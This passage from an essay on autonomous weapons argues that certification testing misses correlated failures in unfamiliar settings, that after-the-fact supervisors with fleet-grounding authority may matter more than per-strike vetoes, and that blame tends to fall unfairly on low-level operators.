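Time to think doesn't help if the information is wrong. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. It was stationary, and missions of this kind usually take days or weeks to plan. Cummings, who describes the case, blames faulty maps and a review that failed to catch the error.

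The best evidence for certification also comes from weapons that need it least. Cummings's main example of a weapon that meets the standard is the Tomahawk missile, which can hit a mapped building from over a thousand miles away more accurately than a pilot can. But a person chooses the building, so a Tomahawk used this way is not an autonomous weapon. Cummings wrote in 2019 that machine-learning vision did not meet the standard for moving or unexpected targets, and that engineers did not know how to prove that a system would. Recognition systems have improved since, but Shaya's radar tests suggest that certification in familiar scenes could be worthless in new ones.

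Such a failure would also repeat itself. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks in each campaign and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, are wrongful. A certified weapon, also making 1,000 attacks per campaign, makes no errors in 29 campaigns out of 30. In the thirtieth it encounters an unfamiliar kind of tractor and gets 30 per cent wrong. Its average error rate is 1 per cent, half that of the soldiers, but all 300 of its wrongful attacks occur in that one campaign. Soldiers who had attacked a few tractors by mistake would probably warn one another, whereas identical munitions would keep making the same error.

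Even a supervisor too slow to stop any single attack could be very useful in that campaign. Someone who reviews the recordings after each strike could notice that a third tractor had been hit and ground the remaining munitions. Certification cannot do this, because testing ends before the munitions encounter the tractors. The supervisor would need a record of what each munition had hit and the authority to suspend the whole fleet, both of which would matter more than a veto on each dive.

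### Blame without control

When a supervised weapon kills the wrong people, the supervisor is an obvious person to blame. Iran attributed the destruction of the Ukrainian airliner to human error. Bode and Watts object that this explanation focuses attention on the operator at the bottom of the chain of command rather than on the people who designed the system and decided how to run it.

It is difficult to hold those people legally responsible. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that many people contribute to each use of such a weapon, and that it is unclear how legal duties are divided among them. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law. Courts could convict a commander who knew that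 an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, but it is much harder to say when a developer has taken part in a war crime. A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty, but only if the breach can be traced to someone who acted for the state.

A fairer practice would hold supervisors responsible only for errors they had the time, information and means to prevent. If a ship's gun fires on a friendly helicopter, investigators should first ask who left the gun in automatic mode while the helicopter was approaching, and then why an operator failed to react in six seconds. Bo and colleagues think digital logs could make investigations easier. Such logs would help if they recorded what was on the supervisor's screen and for how long.

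Overrating the supervisor also endangers civilians. A commander who assumes that the supervisor catches 90 per cent of errors will expect two wrongful attacks per thousand engagements, and may approve the weapon for a town where the true number is twelve. Until somebody has measured the catch rate in similar conditions, the commander's forecast should assume that the supervisor catches no errors.
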